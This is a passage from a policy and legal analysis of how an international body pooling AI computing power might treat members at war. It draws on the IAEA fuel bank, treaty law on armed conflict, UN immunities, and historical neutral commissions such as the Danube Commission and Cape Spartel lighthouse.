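- The country's supply of reactor fuel has been disrupted by exceptional circumstances, and it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest annual findings show no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and the board isn't considering a report about its compliance.
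- The country has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection.

The country pays the market price in advance. It may use the uranium only to generate electricity, under inspection, and may not enrich it further. If a request meets the conditions, the IAEA's Director General can approve it without a new board vote on whether that country deserves the fuel.

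A compute authority could copy much of this. It might keep part of its pool in reserve for any member that had lost access to computing power, had passed its last inspection, kept its chips open to inspectors and paid a published price. Because none of these conditions depends on who started the war, officials would have far less to decide during the fighting, and both sides would know beforehand whether they qualified.

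In a war, though, Brava could fail the inspection condition merely because Arden's bombing had kept the inspectors out. Brava's enemies on the board could also keep a report about it under discussion for months. A wartime version of the condition could rely on the last prewar finding for a fixed period, say a year, at some risk that Brava had cheated since.

The IAEA can also store uranium in steel cylinders for years and deliver a load in a single transaction, after which the recipient has it. Computing time, by contrast, has to be supplied every day, so an authority that approved Brava's request in March could come under pressure to reverse its decision in April. By 2025 no country had publicly drawn on the fuel bank, so its criteria had not yet been tested against a powerful government that wanted a different decision.

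### Four ways to divide the pool

*Equal shares* need the least judgment, because each member gets the same amount of time and the body doesn't have to assess anyone's needs. Small countries do well under this rule, but the members that pay most of the bill would object and might leave. A great power could also bring in friendly small states and expect to use their shares.

Allocating time by *contribution* gives the largest payers a reason to keep paying. The middle-power partnership, most of Forethought's ownership shares, and the division between the EU and the host countries in EuroHPC are all based on it. It also requires little discretion, as long as everyone pays. In a war, a belligerent may run out of money, or sanctions may block its transfers, and its share would then shrink even though nobody had changed the rule.

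In *merit review*, experts judge which projects would make the best use of the computing time. This suits a scientific body, and EuroHPC allocates much of its free computing time this way. During a war, a panel might have to compare Arden's proposal for reading satellite images with Brava's proposal for forecasting floods. Each government would count its rejections and look up the reviewers' nationalities. Even honest reviewers would find it hard to prove that they had ignored the war.

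Allocating by *price* avoids that argument by giving time to whoever pays most. But governments often spend more in war than they would in peacetime, so the richer belligerent could buy most of the pool even under a rule that treated both sides identically. A cap on each member's purchases would limit this. EuroHPC similarly caps commercial use at 20%, although its cap applies to all commercial users together.

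A pool can combine these methods by dividing most of its time by contribution, letting reviewers award some of it, and selling the rest. The treaty would then have to specify which parts continued in a war, because a belligerent cut off from one could seek time from another.

### When two members go to war

Suppose the pool has 1,000,000 identical chips. Arden owns 3,000,000 chips and draws another 400,000 from the pool. Brava owns 500,000 and draws another 200,000. War breaks out, and the body has to decide what to do with their accounts.

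| Decision | Arden's chips | Brava's chips | Arden's compute as a multiple of Brava's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for both | 3,400,000 | 700,000 | 4.9 |
| Suspend both | 3,000,000 | 500,000 | 6.0 |
| Suspend only Brava | 3,400,000 | 500,000 | 6.8 |
| Suspend only Arden | 3,000,000 | 700,000 | 4.3 |

Suspending both sides, which seems neutral, leaves Arden relatively stronger. Arden loses twice as many chips as Brava, but they make up only 12% of its compute, while Brava loses 29%. A training run that would have taken each side 30 days on all its chips now takes Arden 34 days and Brava 42.

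In general, suspending both leaves the balance unchanged only if each side draws on the pool in proportion to the chips it owns:

$$\frac{\text{Arden's draw}}{\text{Arden's own chips}} = \frac{\text{Brava's draw}}{\text{Brava's own chips}}$$

For a suspension to leave the ratio of their compute unchanged, Brava would have to draw only about 67,000 chips while Arden drew 400,000. The effect of a suspension therefore depends on how the body divided the pool in peacetime. If the two countries had split the same 600,000 chips equally, Arden would have had 4.1 times Brava's compute before the suspension and 6.0 times afterwards. If they had split them in proportion to their own chips, the ratio would have been 6.0 both before and after. Weaker members therefore lose more from a suspension of everyone at war if the pool gave them more help in peacetime.

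The director could try to keep the balance at 4.9, but she would have to take all 400,000 chips from Arden and only about 82,000 from Brava. Arden would call this favouritism. She would also need an accurate count of both sides' own chips, which inspectors could no longer provide. And it's unclear why she should protect the balance that happened to exist when the war began.

Continuing as before could also favor one side. If Arden destroyed half of Brava's own chips, it would have 12 times Brava's compute with both countries suspended from the pool, but only 7.6 times with the pool open to both. The pool's share of Brava's computing power would rise from 29% to 44%, giving Arden a stronger reason to demand a suspension or to attack the pool.

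The body also has to decide what to do with the 600,000 chips it takes back. If it gave 200,000 of them to an ally that used them for Arden, Arden's side would have 6.4 times Brava's compute.

These ratios are rough because they assume that both countries use, or could use, every chip for the war. A belligerent might need only enough computing power for a few military systems, and extra chips might make little difference. Arden might also run short of electricity or engineers before it ran short of chips. But whatever the exact numbers, every option, including doing nothing, helps one side compared with another option.

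It would be better for the treaty to settle whether computing time is suspended in wartime, before anyone knows who will fight whom. How the members would vote on a suspension would then matter less. Agreeing on the rule would still be difficult, because countries know roughly how many chips they own. Those with few would want the pool to stay open in wartime, while those with many would lose less if it closed.

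### Holding shares in escrow

As a compromise, the body could hold both sides' shares of computing time in escrow during the war and return them afterwards. Neither government would lose its property for good, and a belligerent that expected its time back would have some reason not to bomb or seize the machines.

During the war, however, escrow has the same effect as suspending both, and Arden still has 6.0 times Brava's compute. If Brava loses the war for lack of computing power, a large credit in its account will do little to make up for the defeat.

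It would also leave the other members with less computing time after the war. Computing time can't be stored, so the body could only promise Arden and Brava time later. After a one-year war, it would owe them the use of 600,000 chips for a year. If it returned that time over three years, they would get 200,000 chips on top of their usual 600,000, and the other members would have 200,000 instead of their usual 400,000. The treaty would also have to specify whether the body owed hours or operations, because newer chips perform more operations in an hour.

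The body could lend the frozen time to other members during the war, which would at least reduce the loss. Leaving 600,000 chips idle instead would be easier to check but would waste them.

Auditors could check most of this, because the body runs the machines and can record who uses them. EuroHPC already requires each site to have a certified procedure for auditing its users' access times and to report on them every year. In a war, auditors accepted by both sides would have to report much more often, perhaps daily.

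Checking who is behind an account is harder, because Arden's army could work through a company in a third country. The EU's rules for gigafactories define foreign access by who ultimately controls a company, directly or indirectly. A compute authority could use the same test, which would catch a subsidiary that Arden owned but would probably miss a friendly government that ran Arden's work under its own name.

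### Barring military use

The body could stay open to both sides for civilian work only, instead of suspending anyone. Hospitals and weather services would keep their computing time, and the body could say that it was helping neither army.

An allocating body would have some advantages over a monitoring body's inspectors. It could require users to submit their code and data, watch the jobs run, and stop any that didn't match the user's application. EuroHPC expects most users to make their results public under open-science rules, although small firms doing private research are exempt. Outsiders can examine those results, but a user with a military purpose would leave that purpose out of the published paper.

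Reviewers often can't tell from code what it will be used for. A weather model helps both farmers and bomber crews. A model trained to find damaged buildings in satellite images can guide rescue workers or assess an air strike. The body could reject obvious weapons projects, but most useful AI is neither clearly military nor clearly civilian, and those decisions would return to the kind of panel that struggles with merit review.

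Once a user has downloaded a model, the body can't see what happens to it. The body could instead keep the models on its own machines, so that users could only send questions and receive answers. It could then keep checking for military use, but only by reading the questions. A government at war would be very unlikely to let an international body read what its ministries were asking, especially if the enemy's citizens worked there.

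Some members might not want a civilian-only rule. Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning should not rely on models whose licences can rule out military use, citing the restrictions on Meta's Llama models. The middle powers they discuss would have the same problem with a civilian-only pool.

Even if the body checked the pool perfectly, a belligerent could move civilian work there and use its own chips for the war. This would free up to 200,000 chips for Brava and 400,000 for Arden. Critics of the 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India similarly argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. If both countries have enough civilian work to move, the ban doesn't change the balance at all, and Arden still has 4.9 times as much compute as Brava for the war and everything else. To prevent the two governments from freeing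 chips this way, the body would have to check how they used the 3,500,000 chips they owned themselves.

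## What war does in law to a treaty and to the body it created

A treaty clause on who keeps computing time in wartime would help only if the treaty still binds two members that are fighting each other. Lawyers once doubted that any treaty could. In 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations ended with the first hostility. The main modern statement of the law is *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft and clarify international law for the UN.

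### Whether the treaty survives

Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between the belligerents or between a belligerent and a country at peace. The commission stopped short of what its special rapporteur, Lucius Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, calls "an outright presumption of continuity", because existing law might not support one. Lawyers have to work through a series of questions instead:

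1. Does the treaty itself provide for war? If it does, those provisions apply.
2. If not, does the ordinary method of interpreting treaties give an answer?
3. If the answer is still unclear, what do the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties suggest? How large, intense and long is the war?
4. Is the treaty of a kind that the commission lists as likely to continue, wholly or partly, because of its subject?

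The list names twelve kinds of treaty, including those on borders, human rights and diplomatic relations. Entry (j) covers "constituent instruments of international organizations", the treaties that set them up, which would include a compute authority's founding treaty. The International Law Commission reasons that an organisation has a legal personality separate from its members', so founding one resembles creating a permanent regime. It found "scant evidence" of modern practice to the contrary. The presumption is rebuttable, and the commission thinks it applies particularly to universal or regional bodies whose mandates include settling disputes peacefully, so a body formed by a few chip-owning states would have a weaker claim to it.

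An international body's work may stop during a war even if its founding treaty survives. The commission leaves it to each organisation's own rules whether members keep taking part, whether activities stop, and whether the body dissolves. A compute authority could therefore keep its legal existence, office and director throughout a war but carry out no data centre inspections.

The articles also leave out agreements between a state and an organisation. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under such agreements, and a compute authority built on that model would have one with each inspected state and another with its host state. The commission thought that including them would complicate the articles too much for too little benefit, since organisations rarely take part in armed conflicts, but it accepted that some of the articles might apply by analogy. A war would strain these agreements more than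 any others a monitoring body has, so each would need its own wartime clause.

Older practice suggests that a treaty can partly survive war. In 1948 the British Foreign Office held that technical treaties with many parties were suspended between belligerents during a war and revived automatically with the peace. The United States likewise held that they stayed in force between belligerents and neutrals. On that approach, Brava could stop sending its chip register to Arden while still owing inspections to the other members. For this to work, the treaty would have to let the inspectors withhold Brava's data from Arden. MIRI's draft does not allow that if the belligerents are the United States and China.

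### Suspending the treaty in self-defence

A state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a war has to notify the other parties. They can object within a "reasonable time", and the dispute then stays open until the states settle it through negotiation, arbitration, a court or some other peaceful means. A state can also lose its right to suspend if it knows the facts and still goes along with the treaty. If Brava admitted inspectors for the first year of the war, Arden might argue that Brava could no longer cite the war as a reason to shut them out. A cautious legal adviser might therefore tell Brava to shut them out as soon as the war starts.

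Article 14 gives a state acting in self-defence a right to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that defence. Suppose Arden invades Brava, and Brava's air defences depend on chips that inspectors visit every month. Brava could argue that the visits would reveal targets to Arden. It could suspend those visits, but Article 14 would not allow it to terminate the treaty or refuse visits that posed no such danger.

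The commission adds that this right does not prevail over provisions designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions. A clause that expressly required inspections in wartime would therefore have a stronger argument for surviving than a general promise to admit inspectors. That argument could fail, because the commission mainly had humanitarian law in mind. It may also be hard to find governments willing to sign such a clause.

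Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty if doing so would benefit it. But the UN Security Council decides who the aggressor is, and until it does, the commission says, the situation remains "in limbo". If Arden or one of its allies were a permanent member of the council, no decision would come. Both governments could then claim self-defence and suspend inspections, and no authority would rule on which of them was lying.

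A compute authority could avoid this problem by adopting wartime rules that don't depend on who started the war, like the IAEA fuel bank's conditions for supply. Such rules would be impartial, but many people would find them unfair to the country that Arden had invaded.

### How much weight the articles have

The articles are not a treaty. In the UN General Assembly's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017), member states emphasised the articles' value as guidance, invited governments to use them as a reference "whenever appropriate", and postponed further discussion without setting a date. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict*, Russia's delegate had called a convention premature. Russia and Sudan also objected to covering civil wars.

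The American delegate, Simonoff (2017), was friendlier to the articles, saying in *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that they reflect the continuity of treaty obligations "when reasonable" and take account of military necessities. A government at war could agree with both statements and still keep inspectors out.

A court could use the articles as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The strength of that evidence varies. The commission concedes that it relied particularly on American practice and that governments are unlikely to supply much more evidence. It has some support on founding treaties from the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and practitioners, which resolved in 1985 that a war between members does not affect a treaty establishing an international organisation.

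### Why the law of neutrality doesn't cover an organisation

Hague Convention V of 1907, the classical text on neutrality in land war, gives rights and duties to states. Belligerents must respect a neutral state's territory and may not move troops across it, and the neutral state must prevent them from doing so. Lawyers generally regard these basic rules as customary law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the principle of neutrality applies to all international armed conflicts, subject to the UN Charter.

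These rules don't cover a compute authority itself, so its founding treaty would have to provide for impartiality, inviolability and continuity. But even a well-drafted treaty binds only its parties, so if Arden had never joined, it would owe the authority nothing under that treaty.

The authority could gain some protection by putting its seat and chips in a neutral country, because an Arden attack on them would also violate that country's territory. The protection would last only as long as the country stayed neutral.

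Neutral members would also have duties. Under the 1907 rules, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone cables, but it must apply any restriction to both sides. A neutral government may not supply war material to a belligerent, though private firms in its country may sell arms to one. If neutral governments paid for a compute pool and Arden's army trained a targeting model on it, Brava could accuse them of supplying war material. They could reply that the pool was more like a telegraph cable, open to everyone. The 1907 rules don't settle that dispute, so neutral governments would have a legal reason to prefer a pool limited to civilian work, even though that limit would be hard to enforce.

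### What the Security Council can override

Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' obligations under the Charter above their obligations under any other agreement. The International Law Commission notes that it is widely accepted that Charter obligations include those arising from binding Security Council decisions.

Suppose the compute treaty lets both belligerents keep their shares of the pool, and the UN Security Council orders all states to deny Arden advanced computing. Every pool member that belongs to the UN would have to obey. The authority is not a UN member, so the order would reach it through governments. Its host state would have to block Arden's access. The other members would have to vote on the authority's board to cut Arden off, because Article 48 of the UN Charter requires states to carry out the Security Council's decisions in the international agencies they belong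 to, and not only directly. The authority would then stop treating the two sides alike without anyone having broken the compute treaty.

Binding Security Council decisions override the treaty under Article 103 of the UN Charter, and no clause in the treaty can prevent this. The treaty can, however, allow exceptions to the equal treatment of belligerents only when such a decision requires them. American or European sanctions and General Assembly recommendations don't override a treaty under Article 103. A director under pressure to drop one side could then point to the treaty and ask for a Security Council decision.

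A binding Security Council decision on sanctions needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, and a permanent member may vote even on a war it is fighting in. The council could therefore cut off two warring states that no permanent member would protect, but not the United States or China. Clauses promising equal treatment would be most vulnerable to being overridden in wars between such unprotected states.

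### Immunity during a war

Immunity protects an organisation's property, archives and staff from a state's courts, police and seizures. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), delivered on 22 October, addresses how this immunity works in wartime. The General Assembly had asked about Israel's obligations towards the UN, other organisations and other states in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel's parliament had passed two laws in October 2024 to stop the work of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

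By ten votes to one, the court found that Israel must fully respect the UN's immunities there. These immunities come from Article 105 of the Charter and a 1946 convention with 162 parties, and the court held that both texts continue to apply in armed conflict. It reasoned that states gave the UN immunities so that it could work independently, and that much of this work takes place in areas of conflict, where the UN most needs the protection.

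The convention protects UN property from search, requisition, confiscation and other interference, "wherever located and by whomsoever held". UN premises are inviolable. If the UN loses control of a building during fighting, the UN decides whether the building still counts as its premises, and states may reject that decision only for the most compelling reasons. The court added that military damage to UN property "may amount to" a violation. The law of war separately determines whether an attack on a data centre would be lawful.

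If a compute treaty copied this wording, ownership would matter. The protection would cover chips that the authority owned in someone else's building, and probably its meters in Brava's data centres. It would not turn a Brava company's data centre into the authority's premises. Chips that a member had only lent to the authority might not be covered either. The UN is also exempt from import and export restrictions on goods for its official use, and a similar exemption could help an authority that needed replacement chips in wartime.

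Inspectors would need protection against charges of spying. UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say and do in their official capacity, and the Secretary-General decides first whether an act was official. He must waive immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Under a similar rule, Brava could not try an inspector just because it believed she had passed its register to Arden. It would have to take the accusation to the authority's director, who might have to waive her immunity. The court accepted that states can have legitimate concerns about abuse, but held that they have no right to revoke immunities unilaterally.

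Immunity doesn't give anyone a right to enter a country. The court said that the UN's presence and activities on Israel's own territory depend on Israel's consent. Israel has no sovereignty in occupied territory, so it doesn't have the same power to decide alone whether the UN can operate there. By the same reasoning, Brava might withdraw its consent to a compute authority's inspections at home, subject to its treaty commitments, but Arden would have less right to expel inspectors from any part of Brava it occupied.

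The advisory opinion concerns the UN, and the court expressly left aside the immunities of other organisations. A compute authority outside the UN would need its own agreement on immunities, preferably joined by many states beyond its own members, and a tribunal to interpret it. Under the 1946 convention, disputes between the UN and a member over immunities go to the ICJ, whose opinion the parties must accept as decisive, but an outside organisation can't request an ICJ opinion on its own.

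The war in Gaza shows how little immunity can protect an international body when a belligerent disputes it. By 20 August 2025, according to UN figures cited by the International Court of Justice, the war had killed 366 UN staff, 360 of them from UNRWA. UNRWA reported that incidents connected with the fighting had affected 312 of its installations. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel* notes that Israel's Foreign Ministry rejected the court's advisory opinion. The General Assembly had not asked the court to decide whether Israel had broken its obligations, though the court said that Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns".

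About 12,000 locally recruited UNRWA employees went on providing services in Gaza while the agency's international staff were shut out. A monitoring body would find it harder to rely on local staff, because Arden would be unlikely to trust a report on Brava's chips written by citizens of Brava.

### When states obey such rules

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), by the American political scientist James Morrow, starts from the fact that states at war can't appeal to a higher power to enforce the law between them. A rule therefore holds only if each side does better by keeping it as long as the other side does, and both sides agree on what it requires. A public treaty helps them agree on that, but it can't give them a reason to comply. On Morrow's reading of the twentieth century, states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, generally failed to spare civilians,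 and had a mixed record on prisoners of war.

Morrow had tested these ideas statistically in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). The dataset he built with Hyeran Jo covers wars between states in the twentieth century. Each entry records how one state behaved towards one enemy in one war, on one of nine issues, so American conduct towards Japan in the Second World War is separate from Japanese conduct towards the United States. Morrow and Jo coded five aspects of each case, including the quality of the data, and derived a single measure of compliance from them, according to *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War*. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book on the subject in The New Rambler Review, says the wars range from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991.

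Morrow found evidence that states reciprocated both violations and restraint. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which makes it clearer what counts as a violation. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Compliance was lower on issues where soldiers had more scope to break the rules on their own.

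That last finding is mildly encouraging for a compute authority. Closing an account, expelling inspectors or seizing a hall full of chips takes a government decision, and the other side would soon notice. But a few engineers could arrange hidden military use of a civilian account without their ministry's knowledge, and the other side might never find out.

The finding about democracies matters more for a treaty between the United States and China. If Morrow's pattern held, other states could infer little from China's ratification about what it would do in a war. But the pattern comes from wars that ended by 1991, and from rules about soldiers rather than international organisations. States that ratify may also be the ones that would have complied anyway. A world war also adds many pairs of enemies to the data, so a few large wars could heavily influence the results.

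### Comparing the gain and the losses

Morrow's argument about self-enforcing rules can be adapted to a guarantee of a neutral body. A belligerent has an interest in respecting the guarantee while:

$$G < p_R R + p_T T + p_S S$$

Here G is what the belligerent would gain by breaking the guarantee. R is the harm from the enemy's retaliation, T the harm from third states' reaction, and S the value of the service it would lose. Each p is the belligerent's estimate of how likely the corresponding loss is. The inequality is an aid to analysis, and nobody has fitted it to data.

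Suppose Arden thinks it would gain 10 units by expelling the inspectors. It sees a 50% chance of losing 12 to retaliation and a 20% chance of losing 15 because third states stop selling it chips. It would also certainly lose a service worth 2. The expected losses are 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, so Arden lets the inspectors stay. If Arden put the chance of a chip embargo at only 10%, the expected losses would fall to 9.5 and it would expel them. In this example, Arden's decision depends on what it expects third states to do, even though they aren't in the war.

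The service term depends on how long the government expects to need the service. If each month is worth s, and there is a chance d that the service will still be available and useful a month later, the future loss is:

$$S = s(d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots) = \frac{sd}{1-d}$$

At d = 0.95, a government that breaks the guarantee loses 19 months' worth of service. A government that expects to collapse soon might put d at 0.5, and then it loses only one month's worth.

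Suspending both belligerents from a compute pool therefore weakens the body's protection. Once cut off, they have no wartime service left to lose, so on this side of the inequality only their hope of regaining computing time after the war protects the body. A pool that stays open gives them more reason to leave it alone. In the earlier example, though, Arden, the stronger side, relied on the pool less than Brava did, so it would have less to lose. A monitoring body gives belligerents even less reason to leave it alone, since its information about the enemy's chips would probably stop early in a war.

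Retaliation may not work either. If Arden expels the inspectors and Brava does the same, Arden escapes inspection and loses only the information it got from inspections in Brava, a loss it might have been ready to accept. Retaliation deters more when Brava can withhold something that Arden wants, and a treaty about computing power alone may not contain any such thing.

The inequality also assumes that a government acts as a single, careful decision-maker. But a local commander may seize a building without orders, and the enemy may mistake the seizure for policy. Morrow (2014) allows for this noise from individual violations and for the chance of strategic advantage, and expects some parties to break their commitments in some wars. Each side's expected losses depend on what the other does, so one misread incident could remove both sides' reasons for restraint.

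*Order within Anarchy*, Morrow's later book, raises another doubt by reporting that violations of the laws of war occur early. The formula for S suggests that governments break guarantees late, when they are losing. Early violations may occur because some governments never meant to comply, or because the gain is largest for whoever strikes first. A wartime guarantee would then be most likely to be broken in the opening days, before the authority's board had met.

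Some scholars would object to leaving out the sense of obligation. Thomas Franck argued that states tend to comply with clear, coherent and widely accepted rules because governments regard them as legitimate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* connects this with self-interest, arguing that soldiers show restraint partly to be seen as lawful and worthy of the same treatment in return. Acting against such motives could be counted as a further loss, and so could the anger of voters at home, which might help explain why ratification made a difference only for democracies.

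But with enough extra terms the inequality would fit any outcome, because one could always say afterwards that the gain must have been larger than the losses. To test the inequality against the guarantees of earlier wars, one has to estimate its terms from what governments knew at the time, such as who supplied them and how much they used the service.

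## Neutral places and works in wartime, from Cape Spartel to Tangier

Between 1865 and 1923, governments signed treaties that declared four places neutral: a Moroccan lighthouse, the works of a river commission in the Danube delta, the Suez Canal and the city of Tangier. All four were fixed places that several countries relied on, as an allocating body's data centres would be, and an army could occupy any of them.

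### The lighthouse at Cape Spartel

Cape Spartel is the Moroccan headland at the Atlantic end of the Strait of Gibraltar. In the 1860s the Sultan of Morocco paid for a lighthouse there, although his country had no fleet. The ships that needed it were foreign, and their governments didn't trust one another to run it. British diplomats feared that a rival running the lighthouse alone could use it as a signal station in a war against Britain. In June 1861, according to *The International Lighthouse at Cape Spartel* (1930), the British envoy John Drummond Hay warned a Moroccan official against giving any foreign government sole control.

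Under a convention signed in 1865, the diplomats of ten foreign countries ran the Cape Spartel lighthouse as a commission. Germany and Russia joined later. The Sultan of Morocco kept his sovereignty, and only his flag flew over the tower. The parties promised to respect the lighthouse's neutrality and to keep paying their contributions, even if they went to war with one another or with Morocco.

The clause promised inviolability and, through continued funding, continuous operation. It needed no rule on impartiality, because ships from both sides could see the light. The lighthouse was also cheap to run. LONSEA's *International Commission of the Cape Spartel Light*, an entry in a database of international organisations, puts the expenses for 1936 at 210,462 francs, which the member governments shared. A government at war would have saved very little by refusing to pay.

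Members of the commission fought each other for four years in the First World War. The commission's wartime budget indicates that it kept paying its keeper, Gumpert, while he was in exile in Spain. His name suggests that he was German, which would explain the exile, since France dominated Morocco by then. The French government apparently paid his replacement. After the war the commission gave Gumpert his job back, and he kept it until he died in 1927.

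So the commission treated its keeper fairly but could not protect him from the power that controlled the country. If a host state expelled an engineer, a compute authority could likewise keep paying her, accept a temporary replacement and take her back afterwards.

### The European Commission of the Danube

After the Crimean War, the 1856 Treaty of Paris set up the European Commission of the Danube, through which seven powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire) would clear the river's silted mouths for seagoing ships. They expected to finish in two years, but the commission lasted until 1948. Its engineers built piers at Sulina, where the river's middle branch meets the Black Sea, and dredged and straightened the channel upstream. Western Europe bought grain from ports on the lower Danube, so governments far from the river had an interest in keeping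 it open.

*The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948* (Ardeleanu 2020) explains that the Public Act of 1865, in effect the Commission's constitution, required all belligerents to respect the Commission's works and establishments equally. The same neutrality covered the port administration at Sulina, the toll office, the engineers who supervised the works and the staff of the seamen's hospital. In 1871 a conference in London extended it to all the administrative and technical staff. The Act and its extension promised that this property and these people would be inviolable, but left open what a belligerent could do to the river around them.

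Over the years, tolls supplied about 96% of the Commission's income. From September 1860 it charged ships according to their size and the depth of water at Sulina. A member that went to war therefore couldn't stop the work by withholding a contribution. In 1868 the Commission borrowed about 3.4 million francs at 4% interest for permanent piers, and every member government except Russia's guaranteed the loan. The Commission was still repaying it when Russia and the Ottoman Empire went to war in 1877. If a belligerent had wrecked the works and the tolls had stopped, Britain, France, Austria-Hungary, Germany and Italy might have had to pay.

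The Commission's police powers depended on the Ottoman Empire, one of the future belligerents. An inspector general and a port captain enforced the Commission's rules on ships of every flag, but the Ottoman government appointed and paid both men, and they gave judgment in the Sultan's name. The powers had the right to station warships at the river mouths, and these could force merchant captains from their own countries to obey. The Commission had its own flag, but its pilot and police boats also had to fly the Ottoman one, as a courtesy to the territorial ruler. When war came in 1877, this meant that a neutral body's boats carried a belligerent's flag.

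### The Danube in the war of 1877–78

To stop Ottoman gunboats from using the river, the Russians sank ships filled with stones near a fork in the delta and heaped more stones on top. They also laid mines. Charles Hartley, the Commission's chief engineer, complained in *The Times* that the dam would undo the Commission's work unless someone removed it quickly. The Ottomans tried to use the Commission's neutrality to shield Sulina from attack, and some of the officials they had appointed to the Commission helped the Ottoman side.

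The Russians attacked Sulina in October 1877. A British warship, the *Cockatrice*, was there to represent the Commission's neutrality. The engineer Karl Kühl stayed in the town throughout the war and persuaded both sides to spare the Commission's property. The fighting damaged the town but left the works intact. Kühl then removed the dam, and by April 1878 the river was open again.

The Commission claimed compensation but never recovered the full cost of clearing the river. It could afford the loss, because its income averaged 1.78 million francs a year from 1876 to 1880, a period that includes the war, while its expenses averaged 1.07 million.

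Inviolability largely held, but continuity failed for months. Impartiality suffered from the officials who took sides, though Kühl's work kept both armies willing to deal with the Commission. Ardeleanu concludes that the Commission's presence saved Sulina from destruction. That is plausible, but the Commission's effect is hard to separate from the warship's. If the Russians had fired on the *Cockatrice* or destroyed piers financed by a loan that five outside powers had guaranteed, they might have brought Britain into the war. In terms of the earlier inequality, this gave them a strong reason to fear third states. They had also promised to remove their obstructions after the war, which suggests they expected to deal with those states again.

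The members then corrected some of the weaknesses that the war had exposed. The 1878 Treaty of Berlin gave the delta to Romania and made the Commission completely independent of the territorial authority. From then on, the Commission appointed, dismissed and paid its own inspector and port captain, who gave judgment in its name. An 1881 agreement also recognised its flag as a sign of its neutrality.

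### The Danube in the two world wars

In July 1914 the Commission's eight members reaffirmed its neutrality. Several members were soon at war with each other, but their delegates met again that autumn and the following spring to discuss the budget, the state of the river mouth and the hospital. Romania, the host state, was still neutral.

The Commission ran short of money while its host country was still neutral. After entering the war in October 1914, the Ottoman Empire closed the Turkish Straits, the only way into the Black Sea from the Mediterranean, and most of the shipping that paid tolls disappeared. The Commission, which had earned more than 3 million francs a year in 1910 and 1911, suspended most of its engineering work and took subsidies from European governments and advances from Romania. Toll income had protected it from a member that refused to pay, but that income depended on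 shipping, which the war had mostly stopped.

Romania joined the Entente, the alliance of Britain, France and Russia, in August 1916. It told the commissioners of enemy states to leave, interned employees, and made the Commission's resources available for the Entente's war effort. It also arrested Fran Vilfan, who had been the Commission's port captain at Sulina, even though the reforms made after 1878 had made him an international official with no duty to the host state.

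Within three months the Central Powers had occupied two thirds of the country. The Romanian commissioner took some of the assets and archives to Odessa, where the Commission's yacht became its headquarters. The resident engineer, a Dane, stayed in Sulina while Russian warships controlled traffic in the delta. By late 1917 the Central Powers had captured the river mouths, and Vilfan returned as the local agent of the Austro-Hungarian company that now ran the river works. The peace treaty that the Central Powers imposed on Romania in May 1918 would have replaced the Commission with a body that excluded Britain and France. Germany's defeat that November prevented this, but by then the Commission had lost its impartiality, its inviolability and most of its work.

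The victors restored the Commission with four members: Britain, France, Italy and Romania. Romanian politicians resented it as a foreign authority on their territory, and in 1938 they won back control of the river police, the pilots and the engineering works. Germany joined in March 1939. That September, Britain and France went to war with Germany, yet all five commissioners attended the October session. They met twice more, and in May 1940 they agreed to prolong the river's neutrality. Romania was again neutral, though the Commission had few powers left for its members to fight over.

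Germany's victories that summer ended this arrangement. In August 1940 Germany demanded that a separate international commission managing the Danube upstream be dissolved, and in September a conference in Vienna replaced it with a German-led council. On the lower river, the Soviet Union, which had returned to the delta by annexing Bessarabia in June, wanted the European Commission dissolved as well. Romania resisted with German and Italian support. The Commission continued to exist formally while the Germans used the river to move military equipment. In 1942 Germany proposed abolishing it, and Romania stalled.

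Romanian governments tried for years to get rid of the Commission, but they came to value it because the alternative was a single great power controlling the mouth of the Danube. A weaker member of a compute authority might defend the authority in wartime for the same reason, even after years of complaining about it.

### The Suez Canal

The Convention of Constantinople, which nine powers signed in October 1888, promised a different kind of neutrality for the Suez Canal. The canal was to be "free and open, in time of war as in time of peace", to merchant ships and warships of every flag. Nobody could blockade it or fight in it, in its ports or within three nautical miles of them. Belligerent warships could pass through as long as they didn't linger. The treaty thus provided for impartiality, inviolability and continuity without excluding armed forces from the canal.

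The Suez Canal Company, an Egyptian company with its head office in Paris, ran the canal and collected the tolls. The British government was its largest shareholder. British troops had also occupied Egypt since 1882, so Britain, which depended most on the canal as its route to India, controlled the land on both sides of it. The convention allowed measures for the defence of Egypt as long as they did not interfere with free use of the canal. Britain at first reserved its freedom of action while the occupation lasted, but gave up most of that reservation in 1904.

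Britain kept the canal open in wars it was not fighting. In 1898 a Spanish squadron passed through on its way to fight the Americans in the Philippines, although it turned back soon afterwards. In 1904 part of Russia's Baltic Fleet used the canal on its way to fight Japan, Britain's ally. In 1935 and 1936 Italy sent troops through to conquer Ethiopia while Britain was applying League of Nations sanctions against it. Closing the canal might have hindered the invasion far more than the sanctions did. To justify keeping it open, British ministers pointed to the convention, but they also feared war with Italy.

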